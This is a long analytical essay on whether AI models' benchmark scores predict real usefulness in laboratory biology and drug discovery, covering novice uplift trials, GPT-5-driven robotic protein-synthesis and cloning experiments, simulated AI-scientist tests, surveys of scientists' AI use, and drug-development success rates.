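Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. If 12 of them succeeded, the success rate at the hands-on step could be as high as 41%, about twice the earlier figure. Of the 48 people who requested materials but didn't finish, 31 had a faulty plan and 17 had a sound one.

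The count of faulty plans may be somewhat too high as a measure of bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues classified people by their last attempt, so a participant counted as having a faulty plan might have started with the right pieces, made a mistake at the bench, and then switched to the wrong ones. Some of the 31 would have failed at the bench even with correct plans.

If all 60 people had started with a sound plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group (32%) would have completed the task. The internet group's actual rate was 18%. Better advice could therefore have turned the model group's slight disadvantage into a clear benefit. This rough estimate is optimistic, because the people who made sound plans were probably also better than average at lab work.

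Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for this task. The reanalysis adds an estimate of how many people were affected by faulty plans. It does not show how many of those plans came from bad answers and how many from bad questions. The two are hard to separate because a model may fail only when the user leaves something out. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better. A newer model might therefore help a novice who asks the same question.

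Tacit knowledge still matters on this account. Of the 29 people with a sound plan, 17 failed, and some of them might have failed even with better advice. But a repeat of the trial with 2026 models could well show more uplift than the forecasters expected.

FutureHouse predicted that a model with high accuracy on LAB-Bench's Cloning Scenarios would probably be useful to molecular biologists. Hong and colleagues chose models from companies that led on those questions and on two other biology tests. Some of the models had beaten the human score on the Cloning Scenarios, yet people who used them did no better at cloning than people without a model. The participants were not molecular biologists, and an expert might have spotted the models' mistakes, so the result doesn't refute the prediction. But it shows that a high score on multiple-choice cloning questions was a poor guide to whether a model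 would help a novice with cloning. The harder cloning tasks in LABBench2 would have been a better guide, since the best models of early 2026 still failed most of them.

### A pilot with ten people

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave more encouraging but much weaker evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

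Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein for three people with ChatGPT and two without.

The difference on the first attempt could easily be luck, even though it looks large. If four of the ten people were going to succeed whichever group they were in, chance would put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the groups more alike by the second attempt.

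Romero-Severson and colleagues' observations of participants are more informative than the totals. While preparing the trial, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound. People repeatedly got instructions from it to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. A written biology test would be unlikely to reveal this error, because it isn't a failure of biological knowledge. The problem seemed to disappear with o1, although participants complained that its long replies slowed them down.

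### Do higher-scoring models help more?

These trials compared high-scoring models with no model, so they can't show whether a model that scores 80% helps more than one that scores 70%. In the two largest, participants could switch freely between models from several companies. Even if people who mostly used one model had done better, this might have been because more capable people preferred it.

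A direct test would randomly assign people to models with different scores, but it would need many more participants than the 2025 trial. Suppose one model raises success at cell culture from 55% to 69%, as in that trial, and a weaker model raises it to 62%. Researchers would need about 720 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two models. The two groups together would be more than nine times the size of the 2025 trial.

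That trial cost $1.9 million, according to Luca Righetti, who worked on it and wrote about it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. That is about $12,400 per participant, so a trial with 1,440 people would cost about $18 million at the same rate. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so the real figure would probably be lower. The trial's cost was comparable to that of a major benchmark. Righetti puts the cost of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million and that of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million. Rerunning a benchmark on a new model costs very little, however, while a new trial needs new participants.

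Trials are also slow. Companies launched four leading models while this one was running. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, which companies could run on every new model between trials. This would be a sensible way to learn whether benchmark scores predict uplift, provided the trials assign people to particular models. If everyone can use every model, each trial yields only one new comparison, and collecting enough comparisons to estimate a correlation would take years.

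Researchers could run trials with fewer people by measuring more about each one. Recording how far each participant gets gives more information than counting only those who finish. Having each person use several models on different questions, as in the alternating design of Zhang and colleagues, removes much of the variation between people, which is large. In cell culture, a person who scored one standard deviation higher on a non-verbal reasoning test had about 1.9 times the odds of success, roughly as large a difference as having a model made.

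Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to run one or more large trials, find the exact points where models help or mislead people, and turn those points into a benchmark for later models. The choice of DNA pieces in the cloning task would be a good candidate, because a wrong choice makes success impossible. The benchmark could use novices' questions unedited, even where they were vague or left out details. But a recorded conversation can test only a model's next reply, because a different reply might have led the novice to ask something else, understand the problem sooner or stop using the model.

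## Models in working laboratories

Trained scientists may well get more from a language model than the novices in the laboratory trials did, and in a robotic laboratory the results don't depend on a beginner's manual skill. Both kinds of laboratory have reported successes, but each report usually covers only one model, so it is hard to connect these successes with benchmark scores.

### The closed loop

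In a closed loop, a model's experiments produce results that the model then uses to design more experiments. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the cheapest mixture of ingredients for making a protein:

1. People set the goal, list the available ingredients and fix limits such as the total volume.
2. The model proposes a batch of recipes in a form that software can read.
3. A program rejects any recipe that the machines cannot carry out.
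4. Robots mix the ingredients, wait for the reaction to finish and measure the protein.
5. Software returns the measurements to the model.
6. The model looks for patterns, revises its ideas and proposes the next batch.

If the robots can test thousands of recipes, a model can be wrong about nine in ten of them and still find an excellent one.

### Cheaper protein

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory in Boston, announced that they had used GPT-5 in such a loop to improve cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins outside living cells. Scientists break open bacteria, collect the liquid inside (the lysate) and add DNA, salts, energy sources and other ingredients. The machinery in the lysate makes the protein that the DNA encodes.

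OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a 40% cut in the cost of the protein. The baseline was a recipe that Olsen and colleagues published in 2025, which made a fluorescent test protein for $698 per gram. The best recipe from the loop made it for $422. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe six rounds of experiments over six months:

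| Round | Plates tested | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 designed recipes without any earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | It received the results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | People began adding ingredients that it had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | It got the internet, analysis tools, fuller data and the baseline paper, and people improved the DNA and lysate |
| 5 | 62 | Little changed from round 4 |
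| 6 | 128 | A rubric written by experts scored its reasoning |

These rounds used 480 plates and 29,527 different recipes. OpenAI gives totals of 580 plates and more than 36,000 recipes, which apparently include other runs.

Performance jumped in round 4, but too many things changed at once to tell how much of the jump came from GPT-5. The model did contribute useful knowledge. Before it saw the baseline paper, it suggested several of the ingredients that made Olsen and colleagues' recipe cheap. It also wrote in its notes that supposedly identical samples gave very different results, which led Ginkgo's staff to change some stock solutions.

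The published figures give a rough breakdown of the 40% drop in cost per gram. The new recipe costs about $1,283 per litre (3.04 grams of protein at $422 per gram), which is 23% less than the baseline's $1,676. It also yields 27% more protein per litre than the baseline, which yields 2.4 grams.

Most of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA, which make up over 90% of the baseline's cost. But the robots added the same amounts of both to every reaction, so GPT-5 did not find these savings by varying the recipe. I estimate that the smaller amounts alone would have cut the cost per gram by about 20% at the baseline's yield. GPT-5's recipes contributed to the higher yield, but people had also improved the lysate. Smith and colleagues took the baseline's yield from the published paper, so differences between the two laboratories may have affected the comparison.

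Ginkgo's staff also wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and bought the new ones. Only two of the 480 plates had seriously flawed designs, one because GPT-5 converted units incorrectly. But these designs had already passed the automatic check. Some designs failed it, so Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed.

OpenAI says the result covers one protein and one version of the method, and that oxygen supply and the shape of the container can strongly affect yields. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, six reached levels visible in a standard gel test. They don't report how many would have reached that level with the baseline recipe.

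They also don't report what another model, or an ordinary optimisation program, would have achieved with the same robots. In an interview summarised in Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, attributes the result to running experiments around the clock and sharing data between them, not to the model being smarter than scientists. Ginkgo sells robotic laboratories, so Kelly has a reason to emphasise the robots, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.

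In the study's first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs, and Smith and colleagues used the scores to decide which designs to run. Both high-scoring and low-scoring designs produced some of the best recipes, and costs kept falling in rounds 4 and 5, when the team no longer used the scores to choose designs. Months of experiments gave no clear sign that designs with higher scores worked better. This is weak evidence against the scores, because the robots never ran designs that scored too low, and such a narrow range can hide a real correlation.

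### A better cloning protocol

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an earlier, simpler version of the loop, in which people did the laboratory work. GPT-5 suggested changes to a standard cloning protocol, which joins two pieces of DNA and puts the product into bacteria. Scientists at Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, ran the experiments and returned the data without offering scientific advice. The final protocol produced 79 times as many correct clones as the original from the same amount of DNA.

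This figure combines a 2.6-fold gain in efficiency from a change to the joining reaction with a 36-fold gain from a change in how the scientists handled the bacteria. The larger gain came from a single batch of 13 suggestions, which GPT-5 made without seeing any results. The five rounds of feedback produced only the smaller gain.

The controls were fairly good. The scientists repeated the final comparison in three independent experiments and sequenced the clones to confirm that they were correct. GPT-5's new joining reaction relied on two added proteins, so the scientists also tested it without one or both, and it did worse. With either protein alone, it did worse than the original protocol, which suggests that the improvement depended on having both.

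The early results were much less reliable because the scientists tested each of the 44 joining reactions only once. Even if all 44 had been equally good, luck alone would have put the best measurement about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean on average. When the scientists retested the top eight, many of the improvements shrank, and one reaction from the fifth round held up best. If OpenAI had reported only the first measurements, it would have exaggerated how much GPT-5 helped.

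OpenAI does not expect the new joining reaction to replace the standard one for most purposes, because the standard one is simpler and more robust. It also says the gains are specific to this set-up.

A cloning benchmark might not have predicted the success of OpenAI's experiment. GPT-5.2, a later model than the one used in the experiment, failed or refused most of the cloning tasks in LABBench2. Those tasks require a complete and correct procedure, while OpenAI's experiment needed only two good suggestions out of the 57 that scientists tested.

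### Testing AI scientists in invented worlds

Simulated laboratories make it much cheaper to compare several models. In June 2026, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, published such a test, *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026). It describes a system called Albert, in which one language model plays several roles, such as proposing theories, choosing the next experiment and carrying it out. Rowstron and Chadha put Albert into five simulated worlds loosely based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal reasoning. Each world has about five hidden rules that differ from those of real science, so a model that relies on textbook knowledge may go wrong. Albert has up to 24 hours to discover the rules using three to six simulated instruments.

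Scores rose sharply over about six months of model releases, but the best model varied from world to world. GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics.

These results are for the best of three attempts, which can be noticeably better than a typical one. For example, a model that is equally likely to find one, two or three rules in each attempt will find two on average, but the best of its three attempts will average about 2.7. A scientist who doesn't know the rules may be unable to tell which attempt was best. Rowstron and Chadha also do not deduct points for false rules, although a false rule could lead a real laboratory to look for something that doesn't exist.

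Rowstron and Chadha's second test resembles the work on protein synthesis. Albert has to combine 40 ingredients into a good material, using noisy measurements, and loses points for running more than 15 experiments. They ran each set-up 50 times and, unlike the protein study, included a pre-written optimisation program for comparison. Letting the models write code or remember strategies from earlier attempts helped surprisingly little. When Albert could write code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 might therefore suit a robotic laboratory with cheap ingredients, but GPT-5.4 would almost certainly be the better choice where each experiment takes a week.

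Rowstron and Chadha warn that their test measures how models search for rules, not whether they can make discoveries in a real laboratory. Wan and Zhu's TwinLab-Bench is more realistic, but they too describe a real laboratory as the goal.

### What scientists use models for

Most scientists don't have a robotic laboratory and use models for other work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), covers how scientists use AI, how much time it saves them and what now holds up their research. It combines an analysis of about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of more than 600 scientists.

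Nearly half of the scientists surveyed said they used AI every day. They reported saving almost seven hours a week on average and spending most of the time saved on more research. The Gemini data show scientists using language models mainly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. They use specialised models for predictions in a particular field, such as the structure of a protein.

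AI seems to help less with experiments. Hall reports in *Scientific American* (*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*) that about 44% of the 637 respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. For 41%, the backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

The time experiments take limits how much a project can gain from faster analysis and writing. Suppose a project takes 10 weeks of reading, analysis and writing and 30 weeks of experiments, one after the other. A model that halves the time spent on reading, analysis and writing shortens the project from 40 weeks to 35. A model that doesn't speed up that work but lets the team skip one experiment in five shortens the project to 34 weeks. The second model would have to be good at choosing experiments, which is where agents did worst on LabBench.

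Hall gives several reasons why experiments lag behind. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction about what a protein does, a biologist has to make the protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Robotic laboratories are also expensive. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise describes how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and funders.

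Checking AI output takes time even when the work isn't done at the bench. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking keeps just over five.

The survey's figures are the scientists' own estimates, and people can easily misjudge how long a task would have taken without help. Codreanu and colleagues recruited respondents through online panels, which Hall notes may have attracted frequent AI users. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, adds that all the respondents were in the United States or Britain. The survey covered science in general, so the results may differ in drug discovery.

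Two studies of other companies' models, both from November 2026, also found that scientists use AI mainly away from the bench. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji analysed messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request required more expertise. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Data analysis was the most prominent use, at 33.7% of sessions according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). But the scientists Anthropic surveyed considered developing ideas and gathering data more important to their results.

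Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports another of Anthropic's findings, that scientists use AI most for work it already does well rather than for the problems they consider hardest. If so, a model's measured ability at a task may be a fair guide to whether scientists will use it for that task. Their use would be some evidence that the model is useful, because people tend to stop using tools that waste their time. But a scientist may use a model every day to tidy data and get no help from it with the decision that determines whether the project succeeds.

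### Why success stories are not enough

Successes like OpenAI's show that a model can contribute to real laboratory work. To learn whether models with higher benchmark scores contribute more, researchers would also need to know how often each model fails.

Laboratories have little reason to publish reports about models that suggest useless experiments. Suppose 90 laboratories try a high-scoring model, 10 try a low-scoring one, and each model succeeds in a tenth of the laboratories that try it. If only the successes are published, readers will see nine reports about the high-scoring model and one about the other. The high score will appear to predict success, although the high-scoring model has more published successes only because more laboratories chose to try it.

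Experts may also have chosen which of the model's ideas to test. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that this happened when Co-Scientist, a Google system that generates hypotheses, searched for drugs against a form of leukaemia. Experts guided the search and decided which experiments to prioritise before laboratories tested the drugs on cells. This is a sensible way to use such a system, but the success rate then depends on the experts as well. If 5 of a model's 100 ideas are good and experts pick 10 that include 4 of the good ones, 40% of the tested ideas will succeed, compared with 5% if all 100 were tested.

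Testing whether benchmark scores predict usefulness requires models with different scores, so even a complete record of successes and failures would not be enough if every laboratory used the same model. The protein and cloning studies each provide one result for GPT-5. They also lack a comparison group, so they can't show whether scientists with the same budget would have done as well without the model. The cloning study showed that its new protocols were better than an old one, but not that a model was needed to find them.

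### Comparisons among trained scientists

In controlled trials by Hong and colleagues and by Romero-Severson and colleagues, novices did laboratory work. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned trained laboratory scientists to different models, or to a model or no model, and then measured how many of their experiments worked. The experiment by Nadgir and colleagues on reproducing published analyses is closer than most, but it involved no laboratory work.

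The largest randomised comparison among working researchers measured how often they revised their papers, an outcome further from laboratory work. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, took 31,020 preprints (papers shared before formal review) from the first half of 2024. They emailed authors AI-generated feedback on about half of the preprints and sent the other authors nothing. Over the next month, papers whose authors got feedback had 12.55% more revisions. Revisions were rare, so this was only one extra revision for every 200 papers.

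The benefit was statistically significant only among less established researchers and those outside English-speaking countries. This could mean that AI feedback helps most when people have few colleagues to ask. However, the study did not compare different models, and a revised paper isn't necessarily a better one. Some authors may also have revised their papers only because an email reminded them to.

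Companies usually compare models on laboratory problems by score. On LabWorkBench, which uses unpublished laboratory data, OpenAI reports 63.2% for GPT-Rosalind and 55.8% for GPT-5.5. Finding out whether the 7.4-point difference matters in laboratory work would require giving each model to a similar group of scientists and counting their successful experiments.

A robotic laboratory could run such a test without recruiting anyone. The 480 plates in the protein study would be enough to give ten models 48 each, as many as GPT-5 used in the round when its performance jumped. Every model would get the same lysate, ingredients and background papers. The laboratory could set aside some plates for an ordinary optimisation program and for random recipes. Splitting each model's plates into several independent runs would show how much of its result was luck. The laboratory could then compare the cost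 of each model's best recipe with the model's benchmark scores. With only ten models, the correlation would be imprecise, and it would apply to a problem where experiments are cheap and results arrive within about a day.

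## From better experiments to better drugs

When the goal of a project is to make protein more cheaply, a robotic laboratory can measure within a day whether a new recipe does so. The goal of a drug project is a medicine that helps patients, and experiments on cells and animals only predict whether a compound will do that. A language model could therefore make a laboratory faster and its experiments more successful without leading to more medicines.

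### Where drugs fail

Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives success rates for 2014 to 2023. The last column of the table, calculated from those rates, shows how many of 1,000 drugs entering Phase 1 would reach the market if a fifth of the failures at one stage became successes and nothing else changed. Without that change, 67 would reach the market.

| Stage | Success rate | Rate with a fifth fewer failures | Drugs approved per 1,000 |
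|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47% | 57.6% | 82 |
| Phase 2 | 28% | 42.4% | 101 |
| Phase 3 | 55% | 64% | 77 |
| Regulator's review | 92% | 93.6% | 68 |

Phase 2, the first serious test of whether a drug works, offers by far the largest gain, partly because it has the most failures to prevent. If the success rate of any one of the three phases instead rose by 20% of its current value, approvals would also rise by 20%. But preventing a failure in Phase 2 saves more money than preventing an earlier one, because a Phase 2 failure also wastes everything the company spent on Phase 1.

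The Phase 1 success rate has fallen from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in the most recent three-year period. Norstella attributes part of the fall to biomarkers, measurements such as the level of a protein in the blood, which can show early that a drug is having no effect. Companies then stop the project before paying for a larger trial. A low Phase 1 success rate can therefore be a sign of good decisions.

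Most failures in later trials happen because the drug doesn't work well enough. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a companion to an essay by Daphne Koller, who heads the AI drug company insitro, cites a study of 640 treatments that entered pivotal trials between 1998 and 2008. Of the treatments that didn't succeed, 57% failed for lack of efficacy, 17% for safety reasons and 22% for commercial or funding reasons. A drug may not work in a trial because its target has little to do with the disease, too little of the drug reaches the right tissue, or the trial enrolled the wrong patients or used the wrong dose.

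*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) combined published figures from 1963 onwards and found that 80% to 91% of drugs entering clinical trials had failed throughout that period. Of the reported failures, 77% had biological causes, including problems with efficacy, safety and absorption. Several of the researchers belong to groups that oppose animal testing, and they present the figures as a reason to replace it. A critic objected that a drug may fail for lack of efficacy because researchers chose the wrong target or patients, not because animal tests misled them. A reply, *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026), agrees that the analysis did not measure how much differences between species contribute to failures.

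### An improvement that did not reach the total

Drug companies have already greatly improved one laboratory prediction. In 1991, about 40% of drug failures happened because the drug was absorbed poorly or did not last in the body. According to Deep Phenotype, companies then began testing for these problems early, and by 2000 the share had fallen to about 10%. Yet Filipova and colleagues found that the overall failure rate peaked at about 91% in the 2000s and 2010s.

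An example with made-up numbers shows why fixing a common cause of failure can lower the failure rate only a little. Suppose that of 100 drugs, 40 fail on absorption, 50 are absorbed but don't work, and 10 succeed. A company replaces the 40 with drugs that the body absorbs well. If these have the same chance of working as the other 60, about 7 of them will succeed. The company has eliminated the cause of 40 failures, but its failure rate has fallen only from 90% to 83%. If it moves to harder diseases at the same time, the rate may not fall at all.

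A language model that predicts absorption better would probably have a similar effect. It would save chemists time and help them make compounds that the body absorbs better, but most of those compounds would still have to pass efficacy tests, and the model would not have improved their chances.

### Where AI could save the most

In a Perspective published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in August 2026, Andreas Bender and colleagues tried to work out which improvements matter most. Shaywitz, a co-author, reports that they modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and probability of success across drug development. Raising the probability of success in clinical trials had the greatest effect, especially around Phase 2.

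This agrees with an earlier model by Bender and Cortés-Ciriano. They concluded in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2021) that choosing which compound to take forward matters more than speed or cost. Szalay writes for the OECD that cutting failures by 20% at every step (for example, from 30% to 24%) would halve the cost of a project. Norstella's rates make that plausible, since the same cut at every clinical stage would raise approvals from 67 to about 146 per 1,000 drugs. Szalay also cites the 2021 paper for an estimate that the best AI guidance at every step would save slightly over $1 billion per new drug.

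The billion-dollar estimate assumes that AI developers concentrate on the applications with the most impact. Bender and colleagues argue in the 2026 Perspective that developers instead put much of their work into finding molecules that bind to a target. Binding data are plentiful, and new predictions are quick to check. Shaywitz compares this focus to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

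Benchmark designers have the same problem, because every question needs a known answer. MedChemBench can include a question about how strongly a compound blocks PRMT5 because somebody has measured it, but nobody will know for years which of two new compounds will help more patients. The benchmarks therefore test models mainly on the parts of drug discovery where AI was already likely to make progress.

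That progress still has some value. Szalay notes that in the earliest phases, running fewer experiments saves more than reducing failures does, and a language model could help cut the number of experiments. But good molecules against familiar targets are not especially scarce. Deep Phenotype reports that about a quarter of the drug–target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets, each with at least 50 drugs. The number of new targets entering development fell from around 100 a year before the pandemic to 30 in 2024. A model that helps a company design another drug against one of those 37 targets may add little for patients, even if it succeeds at every chemical task.

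Helping a team choose its target might be worth more. Drugs whose targets have support from human genetics are about 2.6 times as likely to succeed, according to a 2024 study that Deep Phenotype cites. The painkiller target NaV1.7 has such support. A model that found genetic evidence that a team had missed could affect the result of Phase 2, but it would add nothing for a team that already checks the genetics carefully.

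### More candidates or a better test

Scannell and Bosley argue that drug companies have focused too much on how many candidates they test and too little on how well the tests predict results in people. Chemists in the 1980s and 1990s learned to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year, and DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

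To explain this, Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model in which a company tests many candidates, advances those that score above a threshold, and later learns which are good enough for approval. They varied the number of candidates and the predictive validity of the test, measured as its correlation with the final outcome. When good candidates were rare, raising the correlation by 0.1 could help more than testing ten times as many candidates, and sometimes as much as testing a hundred times as many.

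A simpler calculation shows where this comes from. Give every candidate a true quality and a test score, both with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the correlation between them be *r*. If both follow a bell curve, a candidate with a test score of *s* has an expected quality of *rs*. The best score among *N* candidates is on average *E*(*N*), the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. So if the company picks the candidate with the best score,

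expected quality = *r* × *E*(*N*).

*E*(*N*) is about 2.51 for 100 candidates, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. It grows more and more slowly because the best candidate so far becomes harder to beat. The last column of the table shows how many candidates the worse test would need to match the better one.

| Candidates tested | Expected quality, *r* = 0.4 | Expected quality, *r* = 0.5 | Candidates needed at *r* = 0.4 to match |
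|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.25 | about 700 |
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 | about 23,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 | about 800,000 |

For a company testing 100 candidates, testing ten times as many is worth slightly more (a rise from 1.00 to 1.30) than raising the test's correlation by 0.1 (a rise from 1.00 to 1.25). For a company testing 10,000, the better test is worth as much as testing 80 times as many candidates. Large companies screen hundreds of thousands of compounds, so they have the most to gain from a better test.

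Scannell and Bosley suggest that the tests have become worse on average. When an animal model predicts human results well, researchers use it to find good treatments and then move on to other diseases, where the models are poorer. This is only one hypothesis. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview with Lubroth, Scannell also blames stricter regulation and the growing stock of cheap, effective older drugs that any new one has to beat. He says the number of new drugs per billion dollars has been roughly flat since 2010.

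### Ideas and judgement

Suppose a language model helps chemists propose 1,000 candidates instead of 100. If the laboratory can test all 1,000, the expected quality of the best-scoring one rises from 1.00 to 1.30. If it can still test only 100, and chooses them at random, the expected quality stays at 1.00. If it switches to a quicker test so that it can test all 1,000, and that test correlates at only 0.3 with true quality, the expected quality falls to 0.97.

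This assumes that the model's ideas are no better on average than the chemists'. If they were better by 0.3 standard deviations, testing 100 of them would be as good as testing 1,000 of the chemists'. Benchmarks that score proposed molecules with a program can't show whether the model's ideas are better, because the correlation between the program's scores and results in patients is unknown.

Now suppose a different model improves the team's judgement. One way is to suggest a second test. If two tests each correlate at *r* with true quality and at *c* with each other, the average of their scores correlates with true quality at

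2*r* / √(2 + 2*c*).

With *r* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.28, this comes to 0.5. A company that tests 100 candidates would otherwise need to test seven times as many to get the same improvement. With *c* = 0.9, it is only 0.41, because the second test is mostly wrong in the same cases as the first. A suggested second test is therefore valuable when it goes wrong for different reasons than the first. On LabBench, agents did worst at choosing such experiments.

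The same formula applies to consulting a second language model. In the experiment-ranking test by Tu and colleagues, agents' rankings correlated at 0.33 with the measurements and at 0.52 with each other, so averaging two agents' rankings would raise the correlation with the measurements to only about 0.38.

AstraZeneca's experience suggests that better judgement can make a large difference even without language models. Deep Phenotype reports that the company began requiring stronger evidence about targets, whether drugs reached the right tissue, and which patients to treat. The share of its candidates that completed Phase 3 successfully rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The company made many changes at once and had no control group, so it is hard to tell which helped.

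A model can get better at predicting the next experiment without getting better at predicting what will happen in patients. Deep Phenotype cites a finding that two widely used types of Alzheimer's mice reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes seen in patients. If results in such mice correlated at 0.3 with results in people, a model that predicted every mouse experiment perfectly would still correlate at only 0.3 with results in people. Safety tests have similar limits. In one industry database described by Filipova and colleagues, animal studies had detected 48% of the toxic effects later seen in people.

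Scannell told Lubroth that an AI that learns from poor biological models will only produce wrong answers faster. But the table shows that a better test helps a company more when it tests more candidates. Raising the correlation by 0.1 adds 0.25 to expected quality with 100 candidates and 0.39 with 10,000. Scannell is therefore enthusiastic about companies that first develop an assay close to human disease and then use AI to get more out of it.

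### AI-derived drugs in clinical trials

No AI-discovered drug had won FDA approval by July 2026, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026). Such drugs have done better in Phase 1 trials than in Phase 2.

Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared programmes at small and young drug companies. Over the most recent three years, programmes that used AI had a Phase 1 success rate of 75%, substantially higher than the rate for similar programmes without it. Phase 2 success rates were about the same for both groups, and too few AI programmes had been through Phase 3 to analyse. An earlier analysis, summarised in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase 1 and about 40% in Phase 2.

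The usual explanation is that AI is good at designing safe molecules with drug-like properties, which is mostly what Phase 1 tests for, but has not improved the choice of targets. This fits the argument of Bender and colleagues, as well as Roland's finding that AI-enabled programmes most often use AI to design a molecule, typically for an already known target.

A higher Phase 1 success rate would still be a real gain. If companies had merely pushed weak drugs through Phase 1, more drugs should have failed in Phase 2, and Roland found no sign of that. With a Phase 1 success rate of 75% and Norstella's averages for the later stages, 10.6% of drugs would reach the market instead of 6.7%.

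But both analyses are small. The earlier one covered about 60 molecules in clinical development, which were not a random sample. If 20 of them had finished Phase 2 and 8 had succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 22% to 61%, which includes both Norstella's average and twice that. Companies that use AI may also work on different diseases from other companies and be quicker or slower to abandon a drug. Roland found no change in the success rate of the industry as a whole, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that clinical development took longer in 2025 than in previous years.

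These results are at best weak evidence about language models. Roland does not separate programmes that used them from those that used other kinds of AI, and two of the best-known drugs came from other methods. The review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery: from algorithmic foundations to clinical translation* reports that ISM001-055, Insilico Medicine's drug for a disease that scars the lungs, came from a generative adversarial network. In such a network, one neural network proposes molecules while another tries to tell them from real ones. Insilico's software also picked the target, which makes the drug a more interesting test than most. Its early trial result is encouraging. In Phase 2a, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air on average after 12 weeks, according to IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor.

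The other drug, Takeda's zasocitinib, beat an approved rival in a Phase 3 psoriasis trial in June 2026. IntuitionLabs traces it to physics-based simulations that began around 2016 and were aimed at a target other researchers had already validated. If it wins approval, people will disagree about whether AI discovered it, but the approval would be no evidence of how useful a chatbot's advice is.

There have been failures too. *AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry* reports that programmes from BenevolentAI, Recursion and Exscientia had setbacks in Phase 2 because the drugs did not work well enough or behaved in the body in ways the AI had not predicted.

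### Slow trials and short-lived models

Zasocitinib took about ten years from simulations to its Phase 3 result. A drug chosen with a language model today will probably need most of that time too. Deep Phenotype uses a standard estimate of 108 months from choosing a candidate to launching it: 12 for the remaining preclinical work, 78 for the three phases of trials and 18 for approval and launch. A compound chosen in December 2026 would finish Phase 2 around the end of 2031 and reach the market around the end of 2035.

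Deep Phenotype estimates that AI could remove only 11–17% of the 108 months, or about 12 to 19 months, mainly by finding patients faster and handling data automatically. Doctors spend about half of the total treating patients and waiting to see what happens, and software cannot make a disease progress faster. The estimate is Koller's own and depends on assumptions about how much of each step AI can take over. Even if the saving were twice as large, the result would arrive long after the model that helped choose the compound had gone out of use.

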